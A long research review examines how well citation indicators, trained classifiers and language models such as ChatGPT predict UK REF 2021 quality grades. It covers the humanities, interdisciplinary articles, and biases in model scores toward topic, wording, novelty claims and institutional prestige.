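All of these figures describe articles, but in much of the humanities the most important work appears in books. Thelwall and Cox (2025), in *Estimating the quality of academic books from their descriptions with ChatGPT*, explain why citations are a poor substitute for reading them. The citation databases Scopus and Web of Science cover books from only selected academic publishers, so many books have no record in them. Citations to books often come from other books, so a database that omits those will undercount.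 An earlier study they cite found 50% more citations to books through Google Books than through Scopus. The same gap presumably lowers the citation counts of humanities articles, since Scopus omits many of the monographs that discuss them.

Performances and exhibitions are even harder to assess with citation indicators than monographs are. These tests would have included little of the best work from a university whose historians mostly write monographs, or whose drama department mostly submits productions.

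### Language models against citations, field by field

A language model needs neither citations nor a large set of graded examples, so it might be expected to help the humanities most. The widest test is Thelwall's (2026) *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*, which averaged ChatGPT scores from five runs for each of 107,212 REF 2021 articles. It then compared both these averages and field-normalised citations with the departmental proxy in each unit.

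ChatGPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the proxy in 33 of the 34 units. They correlated with it more strongly than citations did in 26 units when citations were counted up to early 2021, around the time the panels began work, and in 21 units when citations were counted up to the end of 2024. Citations did better most clearly in physics.

An earlier version, *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025), gives more detail by field. Classics was the unit without a positive correlation. Across all articles, the correlation with the proxy was 0.42 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for citations, but this overstates the difference for grading articles within a subject. The citation score has the same average in every field by design, so it can't reflect differences in average grades between fields. ChatGPT's scores do vary between fields, and some of the 0.42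 may come from its higher scores in subjects where panels also gave higher grades.

Within units, ChatGPT-4o had a clear advantage over citations in nine, meaning that the margins of error did not overlap. These were:

- allied health professions;
- psychology;
- biological sciences;
- agriculture;
- computer science;
- engineering;
- architecture;
- business;
- sport.

None of the nine is in the arts and humanities. This may be because the model is no better than citations there, but the samples are too small to tell. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, counted the articles that were usable for this kind of test after removing the shortest abstracts. By the usual approximation, a weak correlation in each unit would have the following margin of error:

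| Unit | Usable articles | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Classics | 55 | ±0.27 |
| Theology and religious studies | 136 | ±0.17 |
| Philosophy | 393 | ±0.10 |
| History | 668 | ±0.08 |
| Engineering | 14,660 | ±0.02 |

The correlations with the proxy are often only 0.1 or 0.2, so it would be easy to miss a real difference between ChatGPT and citations in theology, or the lack of any relationship with quality.

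The composition of a sample can matter as much as its size. An earlier study used up to 200 articles from each unit, taken from the highest- and lowest-scoring departments, and found a negative correlation in clinical medicine. The correlation was positive when nearly all of the unit's articles were included. Thelwall attributes the negative correlation to the unusual specialities of the departments in the small sample. A similarly misleading result in classics would be much harder to discover, because there are no more REF 2021 articles to add.

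The proxy also weakens correlations more in some units than in others. For example, a correlation of 0.15 in a unit where the highest possible is 0.25 would be a better result than 0.25 in a unit where the highest possible is 0.50 (60% of the maximum, against 50%). Thelwall therefore also divided each correlation by its theoretical maximum. In one unit the result was above 1, perhaps because some strong departments there specialise in topics that ChatGPT scores highly.

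ChatGPT seems unlikely to have used public REF results to score articles, although it could in principle have learned which departments did well. It would have to connect an article in one spreadsheet with a department's results in another, and according to *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* it can rarely even identify the department or journal from a title and abstract.

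There is little evidence from individual grades outside medicine and the life sciences. In *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, 2024), ChatGPT scored 51 papers by one author, and the averages of 30 runs correlated at 0.66 with private quality scores. The papers belonged to the unit that covers communication, cultural and media studies, and library and information management, where the correlation with the departmental proxy is only about 0.2. Most of the difference could come from the proxy, or from a wider range of quality among the 51 papers. The result is encouraging for that author's kind of work, but the unit ranges from information science to film and media theory, and one researcher's papers cannot represent all of it.

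The humanities may stay difficult to score because their abstracts are often less informative about quality. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* points out that abstracts in the health and life sciences often make the importance of the work clear, while those in the arts and humanities often do not. A medical abstract may give the sample size, the comparison and the result. A philosophy abstract may present a new argument, but a reader has to follow the argument to judge it. Giving ChatGPT the full text has not solved this so far, as its scores are no better than with abstracts.

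### Scoring books from their descriptions

Thelwall and Cox tested ChatGPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of ChatGPT-4o, on 9,830 books published in 2019 in the social sciences, arts and humanities. They gave the model the REF's quality criteria and each book's title and description, usually the back-cover text without the endorsements, but not the author's name, the publisher or any of the book's contents. They averaged five scores per book.

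No large set of expert grades for books exists, so the scores were compared with the logarithms of the books' citation counts. The correlation was 0.38 for social science books, 0.36 for arts and humanities books, and 0.38 for books Scopus put in both groups. The most common score by far was 3*, and the correlation came mostly from a small number of highly cited books that scored a little higher. No arts and humanities book with more than 150 citations scored below 3*.

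Thelwall and Cox reason that if either citations or ChatGPT scores reflect quality, the correlation between them is evidence that the other does too. This inference is weak because two indicators can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. Textbooks, short books and edited collections tended to have both fewer citations and lower scores, which accounts for part of the correlation. Even a classifier that could only tell a monograph from a textbook would have agreed with citations to some extent. Thelwall and Cox consider the scores too weak for judging individual books, and suggest them as an aid for librarians choosing whole collections. The REF would need to judge individual books, and a panel would read the book rather than the publisher's description of it.

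### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Newer models outperform citations in more fields. Thelwall tested ChatGPT-5 mini, a later small model, and found stronger correlations overall than with ChatGPT-4o. When he averaged scores by department, ChatGPT-5 mini matched panel grades better than citations did in 31 of the 34 units, and the highest correlation was 0.905. Even if all three exceptions were in the arts and humanities, the model did better than citations in seven of the ten units there.

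Outperforming citation indicators is progress, but in the humanities their correlation with quality is close to zero, so a model can beat them and still be of little use to a panel. The 0.905 figure is also the best result from any unit, and it describes departmental averages, which hide most of the errors on single articles.

There is less sign that the gap between the sciences and the humanities is closing. Thelwall (2025) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was marginally weaker than ChatGPT-4o mini and varied between disciplines in a similar way, so the gap isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had no clear advantage in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*. That test covered 2,780 articles in medicine, health and the life sciences, where abstracts already reveal a lot, so it leaves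 open whether reasoning would help models judge arguments in philosophy or history.

Changing how researchers extract a score has helped somewhat. When ChatGPT writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each grade it might have written, and Thelwall and Yang used these probabilities as weights. An article with a 60% probability of 3* and a 40% probability of 4* then scores 3.4 instead of 3. This slightly improved agreement with the proxy, but asking the model to state the percentages itself made agreement much worse. Averaging the scores of ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-5 mini also ranked articles better than using any one of them alone. Finer scores break the ties that make citations so unhelpful for history articles, but they are only useful if the order they produce is related to quality, and the smallest humanities units have too few articles to check this.

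## Research that crosses disciplines

Trained classifiers and citation scores both depend on sorting articles into subjects, but some research does not fit into one subject. A historian and an epidemiologist at different universities might write a paper together on a cholera outbreak, and one may submit it to the history unit and the other to public health.

REF 2021 defined interdisciplinary research as work whose outcomes "could not be achieved within the framework of a single discipline" (*Overview of arrangements for submission and assessment of interdisciplinary research*, 2019). Universities could flag outputs that met this definition, and sub-panels could identify others. The flag was meant to help sub-panels decide who should read an output and to let the funding bodies check afterwards how panels had treated such work, not to affect the grade.

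Researchers testing automated scores had only this flag to identify interdisciplinary work. Thelwall and colleagues take it to mean, in effect, that an article may need expertise from another unit. This reading excludes some work that meets the official definition. For example, psychology and neuroscience share a unit, so a paper combining them may not need expertise from another.

### Why such work is hard to score

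Reviewers judge originality against what their field already knows, and may not know another field well enough to judge originality there. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023), in *Does the perceived quality of interdisciplinary research vary between fields?*, give the example of a paper in econophysics, which applies methods from physics to economic questions. The paper might be excellent physics but poor econometrics.

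*How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) points out that a paper also faces a harder test when it has to meet the standards of several disciplines rather than one. It cites a 1985 study of proposals to the US National Science Foundation, which found that more interdisciplinary proposals tended to get lower grades (a correlation of 0.29). REF 2021 tried to remove this disadvantage by telling sub-panels that it was enough for an output to be original and significant in one contributing field or in how it combined fields. Sub-panels could also ask another sub-panel to assess an output jointly, but they did so for only about 0.3% of outputs.

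An article's grade depends partly on which unit assesses it. Different units gave the same article the same grade only 58.9% of the time, and some units were stricter than others. When units disagreed about an article, Clinical Medicine's grade was on average 0.56 lower than the other unit's, while Sport and Exercise Sciences graded 0.55 higher than the units it disagreed with. When articles on which the units agreed are included, the average differences are about 0.19 and 0.27. A classifier trained on one unit's grades would learn that unit's standards, so a study of athletes' hearts could get a lower predicted grade from a model trained on Clinical Medicine's grades than from one trained on Sport and Exercise Sciences' grades.

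A classifier's training data contains few examples of unusual combinations of disciplines. Thelwall and colleagues warn that a classifier might be biased against humanities-oriented contributions to medicine, which could score badly on that field's usual indicators.

Citation scores have a different problem. When Scopus lists a journal under several fields, the citation score divides by the average of those fields' averages. Take the invented averages from the last section, 0.69 for history and 1.52 for medicine. An article with 3 citations, in a journal listed under both, would have the following scores:

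| Comparison | Divisor | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Both fields | 1.105 | 1.25 |
| Medicine only | 1.52 | 0.91 |

The score of 1.25 is too low if nearly all the article's readers are historians, since 3 citations would then be a real success, and too high if most are medical researchers.

Thelwall and colleagues note that interdisciplinary work sometimes needs longer to collect citations than the three-year minimum in their citation simulation. Some of its value may also lie outside universities, where it produces no citations. One would therefore expect citation-based scoring to disadvantage interdisciplinary articles.

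### What the tests found

The trained classifier showed no such loss. Thelwall and colleagues compared its predictions with the panels' grades in the twelve most predictable units, all in the sciences and medicine except economics. The predictions did not systematically favour flagged or unflagged articles in any unit, although flagged articles may have benefited in economics.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a more cautious procedure called active learning. Panel members would grade a tenth of the articles at a time, starting with a random tenth and then taking those with the least certain predictions. The model would grade the rest only if it could do so with at least 85% accuracy. Again there was no overall shift, and no large shift in any unit.

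The possible gain in economics rests on only 25 articles that universities flagged, out of 1,022 economics articles from 2014 to 2017. At that rate, each run of the main experiment would have predicted grades for about 13 flagged articles. The researchers reported the highest and lowest results from ten runs, but this range shows only how much the result depends on the random split, not how different it might have been with a different 25 flagged articles.

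In the simulation that replaced panel grades with citation-based ones, flagged articles gained in 20 of the 34 units when the grades came from article citations, and in 21 when they came from journal citations. Tossing 34 coins gives 20 or more heads about 20% of the time and 21 or more about 11%, so neither count is good evidence of a general advantage. The paper gives smaller probabilities, 0.081 and 0.054, but these are the chances of exactly 20 and exactly 21.

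Economics and one other unit had larger gains that were statistically significant with both kinds of citation. The other unit is listed in the published text as Politics and International Studies but numbered 18, which is Law in the paper's table. An earlier version of the paper has only the number, so Law seems more likely. Law had 59 flagged articles, and politics had 84.

With 34 units and the usual 95% margins of error, one or two units would show a significant difference by chance even if no real difference existed. The two kinds of citation agree in both units, but this isn't independent confirmation because they describe the same articles. The classifier's result in economics isn't independent either, because it uses largely the same articles and grades, and citations are among its inputs.

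If the gain in economics is real, there are at least two possible explanations, though nobody has tested either. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that established interdisciplinary fields such as econophysics may be highly cited. The panel may also have undervalued work from outside the usual economics journals. Its grades followed the journal unusually closely, with two articles from the same journal getting the same grade 67% of the time in economics, compared with 49% overall.

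### How much the flags can hide

Universities used the interdisciplinary flag very unevenly. Some flagged no outputs in a submission, while others flagged a large majority, according to REF 2021's *Interdisciplinary Research Advisory Panel* (2022). Athene Donald, who chaired that panel, called the use of the flag "somewhat random" and wrote that sub-panels ignored it. Many outputs that fitted the definition had no flag, and some flagged outputs did not fit it.

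The shares of flagged articles in the citation simulation are hard to believe as a measure of interdisciplinarity:

| Unit of assessment | Flagged articles | All articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area studies | 49 | 263 | 19% |
| Sociology | 142 | 850 | 17% |
| Chemistry | 294 | 2,111 | 14% |
| Geography and environmental studies | 105 | 1,949 | 5% |
| Economics | 25 | 1,022 | 2% |

Geography spans the physical and social sciences, yet its articles had a flag less than half as often as those in chemistry.

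Bad flags make a real effect look smaller. If the flags are otherwise unrelated to how an article's score changes, then:

measured shift = true shift × (share of flagged articles that are interdisciplinary − share of unflagged articles that are)

Suppose that 60% of articles flagged as interdisciplinary really are, and that 20% of unflagged articles are too. If a model scored interdisciplinary work 0.1 of a grade too low, a comparison of flagged and unflagged articles would show a bias of only 0.04 of a grade.

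A single unit usually has too few flagged articles to reveal a shift of that size. Half of the 34 units had 105 or fewer. If grades are spread as in the earlier example (5% 1\*, 10% 2\*, 45% 3\* and 40% 4\*) and citation-based grades have a correlation of 0.3 with the panel's, the margin of error with 100 flagged articles is about 0.2 of a grade, five times the shift to be detected.

Results for whole main panels are more informative. The physical sciences and engineering panel had 2,778 flagged articles, which reduces the margin to about 0.04, so a true penalty much above 0.1 would probably have shown up there even with poor flags. The simulation instead showed a weak gain from journal citations in that panel and a weak gain from article citations in the social sciences. The arts and humanities panel had only 402 flagged articles, so a true shift of up to about 0.25 could have gone unnoticed.

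Differences in how often departments flag their articles as interdisciplinary can also distort the result. Departments with high grades tend to lose when citation-based grades replace the panel's. If those departments flagged more of their articles, flagged work would seem to lose even if being interdisciplinary made no difference, and it would seem to gain if departments with lower grades flagged more. In economics, a few universities could have supplied most of the 25 flags.

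The tests also measure machine scores against panel grades, which may themselves be unfair to interdisciplinary work. REF 2021 reports that panel scores were highly consistent whether or not an output was flagged as interdisciplinary, and concludes that flagging brought essentially no advantage or disadvantage. Because the flag was unreliable, this is stronger evidence about flagging than about interdisciplinary research. An earlier review of REF 2014 found little sign of discrimination but suggested that universities might have held interdisciplinary work back for fear of low grades. If some universities still held it back in 2021, the articles in these tests may be the ones that best fitted a single panel.

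### Which fields a paper combines

A result near zero could also come from effects that cancel out. Thelwall and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which interdisciplinary articles sometimes had more citations than the average of their component fields and sometimes fewer. In a 2015 study by Yegros-Yegros and colleagues, papers that drew on more fields tended to have more citations, while papers that combined dissimilar fields tended to have fewer.

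Citation-based scoring might raise the score of a study that combines several branches of biology and lower the score of one that combines biology and philosophy. The REF's interdisciplinary flag does not distinguish between them, so the average bias across flagged articles could be zero even if the scorer overrated one kind and underrated the other.

A similar pattern appears between whole fields. *Role of Interdisciplinarity in Computer Sciences* (2017) divided computer science into 24 fields and found that those with a balanced amount of interdisciplinary work had more impact than very narrow or very mixed ones. A scorer that relied on citations would tend to favour the balanced fields.

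Higher citation rates do not necessarily mean higher quality. *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015) found that interdisciplinary research made scientists more visible but less productive, and that it tended to appear in journals with somewhat higher impact (a correlation of 0.25). It found no sign that the papers were inherently better or worse. Part of its evidence is an indirect measure of quality, the time journals took to process papers, which was about the same whether or not they published a lot of interdisciplinary work. If the conclusion is right, the weak gains in the citation simulation would be a small unearned bonus for interdisciplinary work rather than a correction of the panels.

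### Predictions from several units' models

Thelwall and colleagues proposed using the differences between units to help panels assess interdisciplinary articles. Each unit would have its own model, which would predict grades for articles from all units, except articles from the two most recent years. A sub-panel struggling with an interdisciplinary article could then check predictions from other relevant units' models as well as its own.

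For an econophysics paper, the economics model might give a 70% chance of a 3\*, while the physics model gives a 60% chance of a 4\*. The economics sub-panel would learn that the paper resembles work that physicists rate highly. Since the REF requires originality and significance in only one contributing field, this could be a reason to reread the paper or ask a physicist.

The proposal responds to problems with referring outputs to other sub-panels. In focus groups, some participants said these referrals had caused delays and extra work, and that the other sub-panel might refuse them. Two of these participants independently suggested using predictions instead. But participants from at least one unit had no trouble with interdisciplinary work.

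The predictions would be least useful when a paper's two disciplines are furthest apart. The history model probably has no value, while the medicine model has some, so a panel reading a paper on the history of medicine would get a useful prediction only from the medicine model. The reported accuracy figures measure how well models predict grades in the subjects they were trained on. A physics model that does well on physics articles may do badly on an economics paper, because its training data would contain few similar papers.

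Even if the predictions were accurate, the medicine model might give a paper a lower grade than the sport model because Clinical Medicine is a stricter unit, not because the medical side of the paper is weak.

Sub-panels would see the predictions only after grading at least half of the articles, so that the models could be trained on those grades and the predictions did not influence early judgements. The predictions would therefore come late and save no time. Thelwall and colleagues recommended only a pilot in the next REF, without using the predictions to decide grades.

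### Language models

Language models do not need a unit's past grades or a citation average, so they avoid two of the problems above. There appears to be no published direct test of whether they score interdisciplinary articles fairly. The large studies of REF articles, such as Thelwall and Yang's analysis of 96,800, compare units with each other instead.

One reason is that the grades are missing, so studies such as *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) rely on the departmental proxy, which cannot show whether the panel graded a department's interdisciplinary articles differently from its other articles.

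According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), audits of language-model reviewers have changed the authors and affiliations listed on papers. Researchers cannot vary interdisciplinarity in the same way, because changing the fields a paper combines also changes its content.

The REF's main panels interpret quality differently. The medical and life sciences panel, for instance, gives credit for scale and logistical difficulty. Thelwall and colleagues point out that a large but routine international replication study might therefore get a high grade there and a low one from the arts and humanities panel. Having a language model score the same interdisciplinary article under each panel's criteria would show how much the score depends on the choice of panel, and would not require any panel grades.

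## What language models reward when they score a paper

A language model may not apply a panel's criteria even when the prompt includes them. ChatGPT scores articles about as well from the title and abstract as from the full text, so its scores must depend largely on surface features, such as the topic, the method and the wording. Some of these features may correlate with good research, but others, such as long words, probably have little to do with it.

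### Scoring from a title and abstract

Most studies use the adapted REF criteria for the relevant main panel as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. The request contains the article and, in early studies, began with "Score this article". In his study of research topics, Thelwall used a newer version, in which he asked the model for a short report and a score for rigour, originality and significance in turn, then for an overall report and score, with fractions allowed.

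*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores and written comments that models and experts gave the same articles. The 58 journal articles were by staff of the University of Sheffield's former Information School, which had rated them internally while preparing for the REF. Two colleagues had read each article, and a management team had agreed a final rating. The researchers removed author and journal names and had ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score each article 30 times. The models received the title and abstract, the full text, or the full text without the references. Gemini also received the PDFs.

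Scores from every combination of model and input correlated positively with the school's ratings. With 58 articles, the margins of error are too wide to show which input was best, but there was no sign that more information helped. The PDFs, the only format with the text, figures and references together, had the third-lowest correlation. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the scores are guesses rather than evaluations.

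ChatGPT wrote a report of about 800 words on one 180-word abstract. In another report based only on an abstract, it asked for details about the participants and data coding that the full article already gave. The models often repeated phrases from the criteria, such as "internationally excellent", without explaining why they applied, while the human reviewers made more specific points. One human reviewer wrote that a study's results might be useful locally but were unlikely to matter elsewhere, while Gemini described the same study as internationally excellent. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that authors present their topics as important and that the models have little basis for disagreeing, whereas specialists have views about which topics matter. This may be why the models rarely gave low scores.

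A guess based on an abstract can still be good, because peer reviewers have already checked a published article and its abstract may summarise claims that have survived some scrutiny. Another possible reason full texts don't help is that models struggle to find the relevant parts of a long document. If so, better models might benefit from reading everything.

One test did find a benefit from more text. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, gave Gemma 3 27B, a downloadable Google model, different amounts of each of 1,000 economics papers. With 1% of the text or less, its ratings were almost unrelated to the rank of the journal that published the paper. With half or more, its ratings were clearly higher for papers from higher-ranked journals. But the average paper had about 12,300 words, so 1% is about 120 words, shorter than many abstracts,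 and the test doesn't show that a full text is better than a complete abstract.

### Publication year, field and abstract length

A feature that correlates with high scores isn't necessarily a source of bias, because better articles may have it more often. Researchers can check whether the feature correlates equally strongly with expert grades, or whether two models treat it differently. The most convincing test is to change only that feature in an article, but this is impossible for some features, such as the year of publication.

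Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT-4o mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields once each, based on their titles and abstracts. The articles came from 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. Every journal in the sample belonged to a single field and supplied the same number of articles each year, so changes in average scores over time should not come from differences in the mix of journals.

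Average scores rose from one sampled year to the next in 101 of 104 comparisons. The rise remained in all 26 fields after the researchers allowed for title and abstract length and the first author's country. The correlation between year and score was not large, averaging 0.18 and ranging from 0.08 in mathematics to 0.31 in business. If the rise were steady, a correlation of 0.18 over these 20 years would put an article from 2020 about 0.15 standard deviations above an equally good one from 2014, enough to lift an article from the middle of a ranking to about the 56th percentile.

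Research may have improved since 2003, but much of the rise in scores could come from judging old work by today's standards. An article that introduced a method now in common use looks unoriginal to a reader who doesn't know its date. Thelwall and Kurt recommend dividing each score by the average for its field and year, as researchers already do with citations. This would remove the advantage of newer articles, but it would also hide any real improvement over time.

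Scores also differed between fields. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had the highest averages, and veterinary science had the lowest. Differences in the prompts cannot explain the whole gap, because biochemistry, neuroscience and veterinary science all had the criteria for the medicine and life sciences panel. Nobody can measure whether biochemists do better research than vets, because no group of experts grades both to a common standard. Ranking articles within a REF unit removes differences between units but not between specialities in the same unit. Veterinary science shares a unit with agriculture and food science, so vets could still be at a disadvantage if ChatGPT scored those subjects more highly.

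Articles with longer abstracts tended to score higher in all 26 fields, and the effect was statistically significant in 23. Thelwall and Kurt looked at the five fields where it was strongest and concluded that much of it came from differences between journals. In environmental science, the correlation between length and score was 0.45 across journals but averaged 0.17 among articles in the same journal. Some of the low-scoring journals with short abstracts published summaries for practitioners, such as an article on dental disease in pet rabbits in a German veterinary journal. A panel would probably give such a summary a low grade too.

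REF articles show a less consistent pattern. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, longer abstracts went with higher ChatGPT scores in 22 of the 34 units and with lower scores in seven. The correlation was 0.22 in history but −0.31 in clinical medicine, a subject where Thelwall and Kurt had found one of the strongest positive effects. The direction seems to depend on which articles are in the sample, which would make sense if length mostly indicates the type of journal or article. Adjusting scores for length could therefore make them worse in some fields.

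Year, length and country together explained only about 12% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores within a field, so other factors account for most of the differences in score between articles.

### Topic and method

Thelwall's topic study used 73,489 articles that the publisher MDPI had published in 15 health and life-science journals between 2020 and 2023. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B each scored every article five times from its abstract and five times from its full text. Thelwall then split the articles into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half and looked for words that were more common in one half than in the other. The results for GPT-OSS-120B, using abstracts, include:

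| Word in title or abstract | Share of higher-scoring half | Share of lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Genome | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Mice | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| Patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| Questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| Students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Molecular research scored higher than research with people. This could be partly because some journals are more selective than others. If the journal *Viruses* accepted only the best submissions, articles about viruses would deserve their higher scores. Thelwall therefore repeated the analysis within each journal, where the average quality of articles on different topics should be more similar, and still found many differences between topics.

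Some of these differences look reasonable. Papers containing the word "retrospective", which describes studies of existing records, scored lower in six journals, and those containing "pilot" scored lower in four. A pilot study is small by design, so a lower score for rigour may be fair. The lower scores for papers containing "Romania" or "Saudi", found in two journals each, are harder to defend, although the research from those countries might also have had less funding.

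GPT-OSS-120B scored interview research higher than the REF panels' grades might suggest. The words "interviews", "qualitative" and "thematic" were each associated with higher scores in one journal and with lower scores in none. Unlike the trained classifier, it apparently did not mark such work down, at least in these journals.

Comparing the two models gives firmer evidence of bias. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to research on viruses and genomes, while Gemma 3 gave relatively higher scores to machine learning and randomised trials. If two scorers differ systematically on a topic, at least one must be wrong about it on average. Likewise, GPT-OSS-120B scored machine-learning articles relatively higher from their abstracts than from their full texts, so at least one of those inputs must have led to biased scores.

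This kind of comparison cannot detect a preference that both models share, and these two models shared most of their preferences. The words "we" and "here" topped both lists of high-scoring terms, and research using questionnaires scored poorly with both models. Averaging the two models' scores would dilute only the biases they don't share.

Studies of other subjects have found similar preferences for certain methods. In library and information science, theory, statistics, experiments and algorithms were associated with higher scores, and surveys and research on students with lower ones. In tourism research, ChatGPT-4o mini gave higher scores to articles with theories and advanced statistics and lower scores to those with surveys. The tourism articles' citation rates followed the same pattern, but citations may themselves be biased against surveys, and the study did not compare ChatGPT's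 scores with experts' grades.

Thelwall describes one comparison, in clinical medicine, that did use REF results. Relative to departmental averages, ChatGPT-4o mini scored theoretical biology, such as genetics, higher and clinical studies with patients lower. He suggests that genetics papers often make their originality explicit, whereas clinical research tends to be cautious, very robust and useful to society, and so stands out on only two of the three criteria. However, departments specialise in one or the other, so their averages are weak evidence for this conclusion.

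### Complex writing

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* tests whether ChatGPT gives higher scores to articles whose abstracts are harder to read. Its main measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, an estimate of how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

An abstract with 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word has a grade level of 17.8. Splitting every sentence in two would lower it to 12.9 without changing the research.

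In samples of 500 articles per unit, grade level had much stronger correlations with ChatGPT's scores than with a human's:

| Unit of assessment | Correlation with ChatGPT score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Psychology | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Allied health professions | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Public health | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Good researchers might simply write more complex abstracts. If that were the only reason for ChatGPT's correlation in clinical medicine, the correlation between complexity and quality would have to be at least 0.33, because ChatGPT's scores cannot track quality better than perfectly. The human scores should then follow the same rule:

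corr(complexity, human score) = corr(complexity, quality) × corr(quality, human score)

The left side is 0.12, so the human scores would have to be quite poor measures of quality, with a correlation of no more than about 0.38.

The human scores were Thelwall's own estimates, not the REF panel's. He is an information scientist and may have been less accurate on clinical medicine than a medical panel would have been. The larger set of articles, which uses departmental averages, avoids this problem and gives a similar result. Harder abstracts went with higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 units but with higher departmental grades in only nine.

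Averaging by department weakens correlations, which could explain some of this difference. But it would not normally reverse them, and in six units, departments with abstracts that were harder to read had lower grades. In philosophy, the correlation between the abstracts' reading grade level and departmental grades was −0.11, while the correlation between syllables per word and ChatGPT's scores was 0.21.

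Complexity may also be a proxy for topic. An abstract about transcription factors has longer words than one about patients' diets, so a model that favours molecular biology will also appear to favour long words. Nobody has separated the two effects in the REF data. Either would put an author who studies patients at a disadvantage, but authors can change their sentence length far more easily than their subject.

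### Claims of novelty

In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) studied phrases that authors use to describe their own work as new. They collected 30,303 common three-word phrases from the abstracts of REF 2021 articles and had a small language model pick out 810 that might indicate a claim of novelty. They each checked these independently and kept the 282 that both accepted, such as "for the first" and "a novel approach". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of the 282.

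Abstracts with a novelty phrase had higher average ChatGPT scores in all four main panels, by between 0.08 and 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 4. ChatGPT's averaged scores have a narrow spread, so a difference this small can still change an article's rank. If their standard deviation within a unit were 0.2, a gain of 0.1 would lift an article from the 50th percentile to about the 69th.

The gain was mostly in originality scores. In the medicine and life sciences panel, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and only 0.002 higher for rigour. If ChatGPT simply gave higher scores to confident writing, all three would probably have risen noticeably. It apparently associates the phrases with originality in particular. That is appropriate if the articles really are more original, but the same pattern would appear if ChatGPT accepted claims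 of novelty without evidence.

Compared with departmental grades, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases more favourably in 33 of the 34 units. This suggests that it gives the phrases more weight than panels do, but the grades are departmental averages, so they don't show how panels graded the articles that contained the phrases.

Experiments that changed only the wording are more informative, and Kousha and Thelwall describe several. In one, researchers repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts that had not been accepted by machine-learning conferences, trying to preserve the meaning. Three language models then rated the full papers more highly, although only the abstracts had changed. In another, researchers rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. Five models generally rated the assertive versions higher than the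 originals and the cautious ones lower, though the size of the effect varied between models.

Wording alone can therefore change a score, at least for machine-learning papers. It probably also explains some of the gain in the REF data, but nobody knows how much. This would be unfair to authors who describe their work modestly, because they would receive lower scores than those who promote equally new work.

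Models may also respond to claims of novelty better than they recognise novelty itself. Kousha and Thelwall cite an experiment with 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, in which human reviewers' novelty ratings were related to human funding decisions but not to ChatGPT-4o's choices. The sample was small, and choosing between proposals is a different task from scoring published articles.

### Retracted articles

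Journals retract articles when they discover serious errors or misconduct. Kousha and Thelwall summarise earlier work in which ChatGPT wrote quality reports on retracted articles without mentioning the retractions or the problems behind them, and other models mostly failed to identify well-known retracted articles from their titles and abstracts.

An abstract reporting invented data can look just like an honest one, so a human who read only the abstract could easily miss the problem too. But a panel member can look up an article or examine its data. Checking submissions against a list of retractions would solve the problem for articles on the list, but not for articles with the same faults that no journal has retracted, which would presumably score just as high.

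### Changing only the name or university

None of the REF studies above gave the models the authors' names. To test the effect of including them, several groups have given models the same paper under different author names.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. They paired each of 40 invented author names with four universities and had ChatGPT-4o mini assess every combination 50 times, both as an editor and as a specialist reviewer. Two of the universities, Harvard and Stanford, are prestigious. The other two, Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus, are in the same states but are much less prestigious.

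Papers from the less prestigious universities had quality scores about 1.0% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer. The reviewer also recommended rejecting them more often, 7.2% of the time rather than 6.7%. Gender and race changed the scores by no more than 0.3% on average. Relative to men, women did worse at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 0.6% in the reviewer's score and 1.6 percentage points in rejections.

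These effects are small, but so are the differences between most articles' scores. An article with a REF-style score of 3.2 would drop from the 50th percentile to about the 44th if its score fell by 1% and the standard deviation were again 0.2. The ten papers had already appeared in a leading journal, and few were ever close to rejection. A university's name may matter more for papers near the borderline.

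Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half of which it had accepted. They attributed each paper to authors at eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Cambridge, and at eight lower-ranked ones, such as the universities of Lagos and Rostock. The models rated the papers from 1 to 10. For the accepted papers, four of the models gave these results:

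| Model | Higher rating with stronger institution | Higher rating with weaker institution | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
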